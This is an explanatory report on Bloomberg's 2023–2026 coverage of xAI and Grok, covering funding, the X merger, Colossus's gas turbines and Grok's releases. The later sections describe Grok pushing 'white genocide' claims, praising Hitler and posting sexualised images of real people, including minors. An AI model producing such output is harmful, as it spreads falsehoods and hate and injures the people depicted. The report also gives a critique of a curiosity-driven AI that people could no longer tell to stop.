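# Bloomberg's coverage of xAI and Grok, 2023 to 2026

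## xAI's founding and first funding rounds, 2023 and 2024

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that also answers users and posts images in public on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022. The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence that October, having gone by xAI for all but the last months of its history.

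Bloomberg News is the news service of Bloomberg LP, which sells financial data and news to banks, funds and traders. Its readers include investors and lenders, and much of its reporting on xAI has covered who was investing, at what price, and how quickly the company spent the money. For most of that time, readers could not check the reports against official figures, because xAI was private and published no accounts. Audited numbers appeared only in 2026, when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, filed a prospectus for its own share sale. Until then, readers had information from unnamed sources and, several times, a flat denial from Musk.

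X.AI Corp. was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business register (SilverFlume, *Filing History*, 2023). Musk announced the company on 12 July. Bloomberg's report that day, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023), drew largely on two public sources, the Nevada filing and xAI's new website. The website listed twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI unit DeepMind, and stated that the company's mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Bloomberg's only information on funding came from an April Financial Times report that Musk was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to help fund an AI startup. xAI introduced Grok in November 2023.

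### How Bloomberg reports on a company without accounts

Private fundraising takes place in conversations and confidential papers, so reporters hear about it from participants and their advisers, who usually ask not to be named. Bloomberg's rules for handling these sources are in its style and reporting guide, *The Bloomberg Way*. *Bloomberg Way unveils 25th anniversary edition* (Hester, 2014) described the guide when it was reissued.

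Two internal notes show how editors read those rules. Matthew Winkler, then editor-in-chief, sent a memo to BusinessWeek's staff after Bloomberg bought the magazine in 2009, and Gawker published the leaked memo as *Bloomberg Boss Lectures Businessweek Newbies*. He wrote that Bloomberg uses anonymous sources "reluctantly", when the benefit of news that readers can act on outweighs the lack of a name. He objected to "people familiar with the situation" because it left out how many people there were and how they knew, and he approved of "three people familiar with the meeting". Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, published the other note, in which executive editor Susan Goldberg reminded her staff that the guide forbids quoting unnamed people directly. Reporters paraphrase them instead, so a reader cannot tell whether a source said that investors had signed or only that they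 had promised.

Both notes are much older than xAI, and practice may have changed since. Still, several of Bloomberg's xAI stories use the attribution Winkler disliked, without giving the number of sources, and others rely on one person. *Standards & Values*, from the rival agency Reuters, allows a story based on a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, when a trusted source has direct knowledge, and requires special authorisation.

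Other kinds of evidence are easier to check, but each has limits. Bloomberg reported on a pitch deck, the slides that xAI showed to possible investors. Only the recipients could check the report against the slides, which were also sales material. Anyone can read a regulatory filing, and it commits the company to its contents. The most relevant one here is Form D, a short notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of a private sale of shares. It gives the amount on offer, the amount sold and the number of investors, but not audited accounts or the investors' names. Company announcements and Musk's posts on X are easy to attribute, but they come from a party with an interest in the deal.

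### The $1 billion filing and the January 2024 denial

xAI's first Form D became public on 5 December 2023. For Bloomberg, Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, reported that the company wanted $1 billion and had already raised nearly $135 million, and credited the news site Axios with reporting the filing earlier. CNBC's *Elon Musk’s AI startup — X.AI — files to raise $1 billion* added that four investors had supplied the money, the first of them on 29 November.

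In the form, xAI stated that it had a "binding and enforceable agreement" for the shares still unsold, worth about $865 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering* took this to mean that the company might already have raised the full $1 billion. But a day after the filing, Musk wrote that xAI was "not raising money right now". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk denies report indicating his AI startup, xAI, has raised $500M* (2024) later cited his post alongside the clause. The post is consistent with the form if buyers had already signed for the full $1 billion; otherwise, it contradicted what his company had told the regulator.

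Bloomberg broke the story on 19 January 2024. In *Elon Musk’s AI startup that hopes to leapfrog OpenAI is halfway*, Chapman, Ludlow and Roof (2024) reported that investors had committed $500 million towards the $1 billion goal and that the company was discussing a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion. The reporters attributed this to "people with knowledge of the talks" who were not authorised to speak publicly, and did not say how many there were. They warned that the terms could change, but expected Musk and the investors to settle them within a couple of weeks. Musk had not immediately responded.

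The story also had details that are unlikely to be guesses. Musk had said in November that X's shareholders would own 25% of xAI. One person with knowledge of the arrangement said that, in practice, shareholders would be invited to invest in xAI at least a quarter of what they had put into X, so someone with $10 billion in X would be invited to invest $2.5 billion. Some parties were asking for computing power with or instead of xAI shares.

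Musk denied the report on X the next day, in replies to two users. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Sets The Record Straight, Slams 'Fake News' On xAI Funding* quoted both replies, "This is simply not accurate" and "This is fake news from Bloomberg". Reuters carried the denial in Kaur and Timsina's *Musk denies report his AI company secures $500 million*, but could not reach xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI is "not raising capital"* (2024) pointed out that Musk did not specify what was false. His denial would be consistent with a true figure either above or below $500 million.

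### From $1 billion to $12 billion

Within a week, on 26 January, the Financial Times reported that xAI was in talks to raise a larger sum, up to $6 billion at a valuation of $20 billion, from sources including Hong Kong family offices and Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. Musk issued another denial, saying "I have had no conversations with anyone in this regard". In *Let's talk about why Elon Musk needs $6 billion for xAI*, Garfinkle (2024) asked Greg Osuri, who runs a marketplace for computing power, what the money might be for. Osuri thought it was too much for training one model and too little for making chips, which suggested it was for Musk's own data centre. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis later that year.

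Bloomberg's figures for the deal rose through the spring. It first reported talks about raising $3 billion to $4 billion. On 25 April, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Said to Close In on $6 Billion Fundraising* (2024) cited one person and put the round at $6 billion and the valuation at $18 billion, with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital taking part. On 9 May, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Nears Funding at $18 Billion Value Soon As This Week* (2024) reported that the deal could close within days, but it did not. In late May, the South China Morning Post ran a new Bloomberg report as *Elon Musk’s xAI nears close of deal valuing the artificial intelligence start-up*. It again cited one person, and said that the deal would close in June, that xAI had sought as much as $6.5 billion, and that the deal had been "in motion since last year".

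xAI announced the round on 26 May. The company, in a post by xAI, gave the total as $6 billion and named Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal among the investors. Musk put the valuation at $18 billion "pre-money", that is, before counting the new cash. Adding the $6 billion gives the $24 billion "post-money" figure in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024). Bloomberg had thus had the size, the price and a lead investor's name right a month ahead on a single source, while its forecasts of the closing date missed first on one side and then on the other.

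xAI raised its second $6 billion in December 2024. It filed its *Form D* (2024) on 5 December, according to the SEC's index. Citing the filing, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Raises £4.78B to Ramp up R&D Across His Firms* reported that 97 investors had bought shares, compared with four a year before. Only investors from the spring round could take part. Later that month, xAI named backers including BlackRock and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The Saudi firm Kingdom Holding separately disclosed in a public filing that it had invested roughly $400 million, according to China Daily's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $6b* (2024), which put xAI's total to date at $12 billion.

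With these documents it is possible to go back over the January scoop claim by claim.

| Bloomberg, 19 January 2024 | Evidence from documents and later events | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| xAI wanted $1 billion | The December 2023 Form D gives the same target | Supported |
| Valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion under discussion | $18 billion before new cash in May 2024 | Consistent, for a much larger round |
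| X's investors would probably back xAI too | Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Fidelity and Alwaleed all did | Supported |
| Terms final within a couple of weeks | xAI announced the round four months later | Wrong |
| Investors had committed $500 million | No public document gives a figure for that date | Unresolved |

The headline used the figure in the last row, half a billion dollars, which does not match the December filing. The filing records $135 million in completed sales and, if its clause about a binding agreement is read literally, buyers for the rest of the offering. Bloomberg's sources may have been counting promises that had not yet become contracts, or the clause may have overstated what xAI had secured.

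The later rounds also do not show whether investors had pledged $500 million by 19 January. They do show that xAI was raising money on a very large scale, and they make Musk's statement of 26 January, that he had talked to nobody, hard to believe, because four months later he closed a $6 billion round, the size the Financial Times had reported. If Bloomberg's source in late May was right, the $1 billion plan grew into the $6 billion one, so no $1 billion round ever closed that could be compared with the "halfway" figure. The $12 billion total fits that account, because two rounds of $6 billion make up all of it. Settling the question would require a dated list of commitments, which a Form D does not contain. Musk may well have been right about the number and still have given readers a false idea of what his company was doing.

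### Safety in the early coverage

Musk presented xAI from the start as a response to the dangers of AI. In a Fox News interview in April 2023, he proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and said it might be "the best path to safety". Reuters reported the interview under the headline *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*. He explained his reasoning on the day xAI launched, in an online discussion with two members of Congress. He said he would pause work on advanced AI if he could, but thought that unrealistic, so he had decided to build an advanced AI "in a good way". CNBC covered the discussion in *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, which appeared on NBC San Diego's site.

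Musk argued that an AI whose strongest drive is to understand the universe would favour human survival, because it would want to keep interesting things in the universe and humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, partly because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and partly because he feared that a system with a built-in moral code could flip and pursue the opposite.

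Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shared Musk's unease about fixing one group's values in a machine, but he thought the plan would fail, and would be dangerous if it succeeded. Scientists' interest in fruit flies does not benefit the flies, and a curious superintelligence might study human suffering as readily as human happiness, or lose interest once it had learned enough. He also objected that training might not produce curiosity, because developers reward behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce that behaviour. A machine that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore well during training, but might later prefer the solar system empty because it would be easier to know completely. Alexander granted that this difficulty is no worse for xAI than for other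 developers, but added that people can tell an AI built to follow orders to stop, and would lose that control over one built to follow its curiosity.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes much the same two objections and cites Grok's later harmful outputs to support the one about training.

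Bloomberg's early xAI stories covered little of this debate. In a public talk on 14 July 2023, Musk repeated the case for truth-seeking as a safety method, and Fortune's *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) focused on it. Bloomberg's story on the same talk, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023), reported that xAI aimed to develop artificial general intelligence safely, and quoted Musk's wish for a "good AGI". The version that Fortune republished does not include the truth-seeking argument. It does quote Kyle Kosic, an xAI engineer who had come from OpenAI, on a different danger, that a few companies might monopolise AI.

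Bloomberg paid more attention to the tension between Musk's warnings and his new business. In March 2023 he signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the Nevada register shows that he incorporated xAI the same month. Metz and McBride raised this with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and of the AI company Inflection, who said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while speeding up one's own effort. Hoffman had a competing company to promote, but the dates support his criticism. The story's only concrete fact about safety arrangements at xAI was that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential danger from AI, was advising the company.

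When Bloomberg turned to xAI's fundraising, it mentioned safety only in a sentence or two about Musk's background. In December 2023 Wagner wrote that Musk had "deep reservations" about AI and had backed the pause. Bloomberg's report on the $6 billion round, which ran as The Edge Singapore's *Musk’s xAI raises US$6 bil in bid to challenge OpenAI*, noted that he had urged caution because of the technology's dangers and had joined the call for a pause. The rest covered Grok, the investors and the price. xAI itself had said little more about safety. In its announcement, it promised AI that would be "truthful, competent, and maximally beneficial for all of humanity", and said the money would go toward bringing products to market, building infrastructure and speeding up research and development.

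## The merger with X, Colossus and the cost of growth, 2025

By the end of 2024, xAI had raised $12 billion. In 2025 it took over the social network X, started a second data centre and planned to buy chips that would cost more than $12 billion.

### How Musk priced the merger

Musk announced xAI's takeover of X in a post on 28 March 2025. X's owners received shares in the combined company instead of cash. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, which was $45 billion less $12 billion of debt. Those valuations gave X's owners about 29% of the new parent company, XAI Holdings.

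Bloomberg's first story, by Turner (2025), *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*, relied on Musk's post and called the deal a surprise. It also cited two earlier Bloomberg reports on the companies' valuations. In February, Musk had been sounding out investors in xAI at a valuation of about $75 billion. In March, X had raised nearly $1 billion at a valuation in line with the $44 billion he paid for it in 2022.

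A fuller version by Wagner and Roof, *Musk's xAI startup swallows up X social network in surprise deal*, added details from unnamed people. One put the combined company's value at more than $100 billion, excluding debt. Others said Morgan Stanley was the only bank on the deal and represented both sides. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also represented both sides. Its notice, *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), lists Musk, xAI and X as clients and repeats the prices Musk gave.

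Nobody independent of Musk had bargained over the terms of the merger. In *X x xAI* (2025), Matt Levine, who writes Bloomberg's Money Stuff newsletter, called the prices "reasonably plausible though not clearly validated by arm's-length transactions", meaning deals between parties who each look after their own interests. xAI's last completed funding round, in December, had valued it at $51 billion, well below the merger price. X's recent round did match the merger price, but some of the money came from Musk, and Levine wondered whether the merger was already being prepared at the time. In hindsight, he wrote, the round looked a little as if Musk had designed it to support the price. Levine offered this as a suspicion and had no document to prove it.

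The clearest winners were X's investors, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025) indicates. Fidelity had marked down its stake in X by more than 70% as recently as November, according to Wagner and Roof, and X's advertising business was still about half the size it had been before Musk bought the company. X's lenders also gained, because a more valuable company now backed the debt. The possible losers were people who owned shares in xAI but not in X. Levine guessed that these were mainly employees. He compared their position with that of Tesla shareholders who sued unsuccessfully after Musk had Tesla buy his solar company, SolarCity. He didn't expect a similar fight over this deal, because people invest in Musk's private companies when they trust him to make the decisions.

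Techdirt's *The X/xAI Shell Game* was harsher, arguing that xAI's investors had overpaid for a damaged business. It also put X's existing stake in xAI at 12%, which fits Wagner and Roof's figure of $6 billion in January, when xAI was valued at $51 billion. At the merger price, the stake would have been worth nearly $10 billion. If Musk counted it in X's $33 billion valuation, more than a quarter of what xAI bought was its own shares.

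*Twitter Backers' Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that X's investors stood to earn a return of nearly 200%. That return depended on a later merger with SpaceX, so it doesn't show whether $33 billion was a fair price for X in March 2025.

### Colossus and its turbines

When he announced the merger, Musk praised xAI for building data centres "at unprecedented speed and scale". The first Colossus supports his claim about speed. *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (Michigan Public, 2024) described how xAI took over a factory in South Memphis in 2024. xAI says it built a data centre there with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days. For Colossus 2, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

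Much of the detail about the sites came from outlets other than Bloomberg, whose own reporting added most on how xAI paid for its expansion. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025, citing one source, that xAI would buy 300,000 Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 at a cost of at least $18 billion. That sum excluded servers and other equipment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI reportedly will spend $18B+ more on Nvidia chips* (2025). In December, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reported that a third building would bring xAI's computing capacity to almost 2 gigawatts, about two-thirds of Memphis's peak electricity demand. The 2-gigawatt figure came from a post by Musk, and Bloomberg credited the news site The Information with reporting that the building was in Southaven, Mississippi, next to Colossus 2.

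Building quickly also had drawbacks for people living nearby. The Memphis grid could not at first supply enough power, so xAI installed gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported for E&E News that the company had run as many as 35 turbines without permits or pollution controls. It applied for permits about six months after it started running the turbines.

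The dispute was over whether temporary turbines need a permit. Local officials said that an exemption let xAI run them for up to 364 days without one. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that the exemption did not cover turbines, and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. Fortune (2025) reported both positions in June 2025, when the civil rights organisation NAACP gave formal notice that it intended to sue. On 2 July the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that xAI was still using other turbines that the permit did not cover (*Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center*, 2025).

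To power Colossus 2, xAI bought a former power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators temporarily approved turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in Memphis, and SemiAnalysis pointed out that this was true because they were in Southaven. Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026, when about 20 were already running, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

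Bloomberg's legal news service, Bloomberg Law, covered the resulting lawsuit in *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The complaint of 14 April alleged that xAI had been installing and running turbines in Southaven without the required permits since August 2025. It counted 27 turbines and asked for penalties of up to $124,400 for each day of violation. It warned of nitrogen oxides, fine particles and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Mississippi had treated the turbines as exempt because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year. The NAACP argued that a state regulator has no power to exempt equipment that needs a permit under the federal Clean Air Act. The US Environmental Protection Agency had likewise announced in January that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use.

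Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports that in May the NAACP asked the judge to shut the plant down and alleged that xAI had added six more turbines. Both articles disclose that Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, has received money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of Bloomberg's owner. That connection is relevant, but the articles attribute the allegations to court papers, which anyone can check.

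*xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the largest count, taken from regulators' emails. In September, Gaffney reported in Scientific American (*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*) that dozens of temporary turbines were still powering the expansion. On 30 October 2026, Earthjustice announced that the court had refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not find that xAI broke the law.

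### The $1 billion a month story

By June 2025, xAI was asking investors to lend it money, and some of them hesitated. The company gave selected investors more detail about its finances. *Can Morgan Stanley sell Musk AI firm debt* (Arroyo and Shah, 2025) cited those details and people "briefed on the company's financials" in reporting that xAI was burning $1 billion a month and expected to burn about $13 billion over the year. The annual figure was for levered cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid what it owes its lenders.

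xAI expected revenue of $500 million in 2025 and planned to burn $26 in cash for every dollar of revenue. It forecast more than $2 billion of revenue in 2026 and a profit by 2027. OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025.

To cover the gap, xAI wanted to raise $9.3 billion, with $4.3 billion in new equity and $5 billion in debt that Morgan Stanley was helping to arrange. It planned to spend more than half within three months, and to raise another $6.4 billion in 2026. Arroyo and Shah wrote that xAI had $4 billion left at the beginning of the first quarter and expected to spend almost all of it in the second, but at $1 billion a month, most of that money would have been gone by the end of March. They may have meant that xAI had $4 billion left at the end of the first quarter.

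An xAI spokesperson declined to comment. Musk replied to a post about the article with "Bloomberg is talking nonsense". He did not identify any figure as wrong, nor had he done so in his January 2024 denial.

The figures are more believable than Musk's reply suggests because xAI gave them to potential lenders. A company has little reason to exaggerate its spending to lenders, though it has reason to be optimistic about revenue. The valuation also needs to be treated with care. xAI told potential investors that its value had risen from $51 billion at the end of 2024 to $80 billion at the end of March, three days after the merger, so the later figure was probably the price Musk himself had set.

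Bloomberg reported on xAI's finances again on 8 January 2026, citing internal documents. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *Elon Musk’s xAI quarterly net loss widens to $1.46 billion*, xAI had spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. The net loss was $1.46 billion in the third quarter, up from $1 billion in the second, and revenue had nearly doubled to $107 million. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" to Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

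If the documents are accurate, the June story was close to right about the pace of spending. They show spending of $7.8 billion over nine months, or about $870 million a month, which is about 13% below the headline figure. The full-year spending forecast of $13 billion looks less reliable, because xAI would have had to spend $5.2 billion in the last quarter, twice its earlier monthly rate. The revenue forecast of $500 million looks worse, because second-quarter revenue was only a little over half the third quarter's $107 million. Even if the first quarter had matched the third, xAI would have needed about $230 million in the fourth.

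The quarterly losses are much smaller than the cash spending. The two are consistent because a company pays for chips when it buys them but records the cost over the years it uses them. The revenue figures cannot include X's advertising revenue, which the research firm Emarketer estimated at $2.26 billion for 2025. X also brought interest payments, which exceeded $1.3 billion a year at the end of 2024, according to Techzine's *Musk hopes to raise $20 billion for xAI*, citing Bloomberg.

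Both accounts of xAI's spending come from Bloomberg's sources. One relies on documents and the other on people describing a presentation, and the two roughly agree. Arroyo and Shah describe a company that was running through its cash and had far less revenue than its rivals, but they do not mention safety or discuss how that pressure might affect the care xAI took with Grok.

### Who pays if xAI stops paying

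In October, Bloomberg reported a way of buying chips that kept much of the debt off xAI itself. The plan was for $20 billion, with a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for the deal, between the investors and xAI. It would work as follows:

1. Investors put about $7.5 billion of equity into the vehicle, and lenders provide up to $12.5 billion of debt.
2. The vehicle buys Nvidia processors for Colossus 2.
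3. xAI rents the processors from the vehicle for five years.
4. The rent repays the lenders and, if enough is left, gives the equity investors their return.

People with knowledge of the matter said Nvidia would supply up to $2 billion of the equity. They said Valor Capital, which had backed Musk before, would lead that part of the deal, and the investment firms Apollo and Diameter would join the lenders. Two licensed copies of the story differ on what Nvidia was buying. The headline of Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding* describes an investment in xAI. The text of Bloomberg's *Nvidia to finance Musk’s xAI chips as part of $20b deal* (2025), as China Daily's Hong Kong edition ran it, places both the equity and the debt in the vehicle. An investor in the vehicle owns part of the chips and the rental contract but has no share in Grok's profits.

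If xAI stopped paying, the equity investors, including Nvidia, would normally take the first loss. The vehicle could take back the chips and sell them or rent them to someone else, and the lenders would have first claim on the proceeds. If the vehicle still owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $7 billion, the lenders would lose $3 billion and the equity investors would get nothing. If the chips sold for $12 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the equity investors would get the remaining $2 billion.

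Bloomberg reported that the chips rather than the company backed the debt, so lenders could not count on seizing xAI's other assets. The vehicle might still sue for unpaid rent, but neither copy of the story reports a guarantee from xAI or Musk. The lenders were therefore relying partly on the chips' resale value in a few years. Demand for computing power was strong enough in 2026 for Anthropic to rent Colossus 1, but newer chips could still reduce the value of old ones. Nvidia could lose up to $2 billion on its stake in the vehicle, but its position was safer than that of other shareholders because it would also receive the money the vehicle spent on its processors.

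The article does not discuss safety either. The doubt it raises about more computing power is whether it still makes AI models much better.

### Funding reports and denials

xAI also turned to Musk's other companies. In March, Levine had described a pattern in which a successful Musk company subsidises or buys a struggling one, and xAI was then the rescuer. By July, Levine (2025), in *Musk Has Money and xAI Wants Some*, was setting out the finances of Tesla, which had about $37 billion in cash and short-term investments. Bloomberg's October story noted that SpaceX had already been a source of investment and that Tesla's shareholders would vote on whether to follow.

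Some of Bloomberg's reports on outside investment in xAI were better sourced than others. In April it cited people familiar with the matter for the size of the round but only one of them for the valuation, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI Holdings in talks to raise $20 billion from investors*. Techzine reported that the talks were at an early stage. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (July 2025) and *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (September 2025) each relied on a single source for the main terms.

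| Bloomberg's report in 2025 | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April: talks on about $20 billion, at more than $120 billion | xAI did not immediately respond | Bloomberg wrote in July that xAI had raised $10 billion, half of it debt |
| 11 July: talks on another $10 billion, at up to $200 billion | Musk: "not seeking funding right now" | Bloomberg reported a round of that size and price in September |
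| 19 September: over $10 billion raised, at $200 billion | Musk, that month: "not raising any capital right now" | Bloomberg reported in October that the round was still open and had doubled |
| October: $20 billion, up to $12.5 billion of it debt | xAI did not respond | xAI announced a $20 billion round on 6 January 2026 |

Musk's July post added, "We have plenty of capital." A month earlier, xAI had been telling investors that it would spend more than half of its next $9.3 billion within three months. Both denials include "right now", so they do not rule out talks that had paused or not formally begun. If the vehicle was to raise the money, Musk could also have argued in September that xAI itself was not raising any. Either post could be read to mean that no large round was coming, but one had come by January.

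xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion, and named Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Nvidia among the investors, as Bloomberg had. The announcement gave no valuation, amounts for individual investors or division between debt and equity, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. The $200 billion valuation, Nvidia's $2 billion and the use of a special-purpose vehicle therefore still rested on Bloomberg's sources. The $230 billion valuation in some coverage of the January round came from a CNBC report in November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026).

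It is also unclear whether January's $20 billion was the same money as October's. Bloomberg treated it as one deal that had been "in the works for months", but xAI called it a Series E, a name startups usually give to a share sale. If the whole sum was equity, the October split between equity and debt does not apply. If it included the debt, investors bought far less than $20 billion of equity.

xAI said it would spend the money on infrastructure, products and research. The announcement does not mention safety. Among the advances of 2025 it lists Grok Imagine, the company's tool for generating and editing images.

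## Grok's releases and harmful outputs, 2025 to January 2026

xAI was raising this money to build better versions of Grok, and Bloomberg covered their launches mainly as moves in a race with OpenAI and Google. On 13 February 2025, Musk told a conference in Dubai by video that he sometimes thought the coming model, Grok 3, was "scary smart". The phrase went into the headline of Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). According to the full story, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished, Musk did not want to be "hasty" about releasing the model, although he expected to do so within a week or two. He also joked that he hoped AI would be kind to humanity in years to come.

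xAI launched Grok 3 four days later. Thomson (2025), in *Musk's xAI unveils new AI chatbot Grok-3 to rival ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, reported the company's claim that it beat models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in tests of maths, science and coding. She then wrote, without attributing the judgement to xAI, that Grok now appeared to be ahead of OpenAI's latest ChatGPT. The only evidence in the story was xAI's own presentation.

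Grok 4 followed on 9 July. Bloomberg's report, which Gulf News ran as *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 amid controversy*, quoted Musk's claim that the model was "smarter than almost all graduate students, in all disciplines, simultaneously". It also repeated Bloomberg's June figure that xAI was burning $1 billion a month.

Neither launch story mentions tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or the framework that xAI published for managing such risks. Bloomberg may have covered either subject elsewhere, since two stories are a small part of its output. Its reporting on Grok's harmful outputs dealt with damage that people could already see, including false claims and hate speech in 2025 and harm to identifiable people whose photos Grok had altered in January 2026.

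### The "white genocide" and antisemitic posts

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about a plot to wipe out the country's white population, when users asked about other things. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) covered xAI's explanation. The full text, on the South African site TechCentral, lists posts about business software, baseball salaries and puppies among those that set off the replies. One reply compared changing software to swapping a Lego castle for wooden blocks, then, a few sentences later, turned to the "conflicting" evidence on South Africa.

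xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message. An employee's change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to block unreviewed changes, publish the prompts for anyone to read, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

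Bloomberg added that Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the same false theory, and that the US had recently admitted white South Africans as refugees. The story does not identify the employee or give a motive, so it relies entirely on xAI's account of the cause.

Publishing the prompts soon helped outsiders see what the company was doing. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI added an instruction over the 4 July weekend that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour, according to the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

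xAI's explanation of the cause changed over the week. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quoted the company's first statement, from 8 July, in which xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts and was "training only truth-seeking". Musk had presented truth-seeking in 2023 as a route to safe AI. CBS News quoted a post from 9 July in which Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

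By Friday, xAI had apologised for "horrific behavior". It now blamed an update whose "deprecated code" (old code that should no longer have been in use) had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The safeguard promised in May was aimed at employees who changed Grok without permission, but the faulty update in July came from the company itself.

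Bloomberg's Grok 4 story appeared before the apology. It reported that Musk told viewers of the launch, "We need to make sure that the AI is a good AI," but that he did not acknowledge the posts. The story also quoted Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloglu, who told Bloomberg News that Grok's "tailored profanity" was unacceptable and threatened to ban X if the company did not prevent it. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, had resigned hours before the launch, but Bloomberg did not say the posts were the reason.

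### Clearance for federal agencies

Eleven weeks after the antisemitic posts, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US government, agreed to let federal agencies buy Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) gave the price as $0.42 per organisation until March 2027, while OpenAI was charging $1 a year. The GSA said the deal had the lowest price and longest term of any agreement in its programme, and xAI would supply engineers to help agencies set Grok up.

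"Cleared" suggests that Grok had passed a review, but the story describes a purchasing agreement and does not mention a safety test. Its last paragraph reports that some Democrats in Congress and dozens of left-leaning advocacy groups called Grok unsafe for government work because of its inaccuracies, hate speech and ideological bias. Bloomberg did not name any of these critics, describe the July posts or report a reply from the GSA.

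### The nudifying images of January 2026

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok for nudifying images, which are AI-altered pictures that make a real person appear undressed or nearly so. They usually did this by replying to someone else's photo, and Grok posted the result publicly. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

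Insurance Journal ran Bloomberg's 2 January story as *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). It reported that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, which xAI's policy forbids. The French government had called some of Grok's output "clearly illegal" and referred it to prosecutors. India's IT ministry wanted a full review of Grok's safety features.

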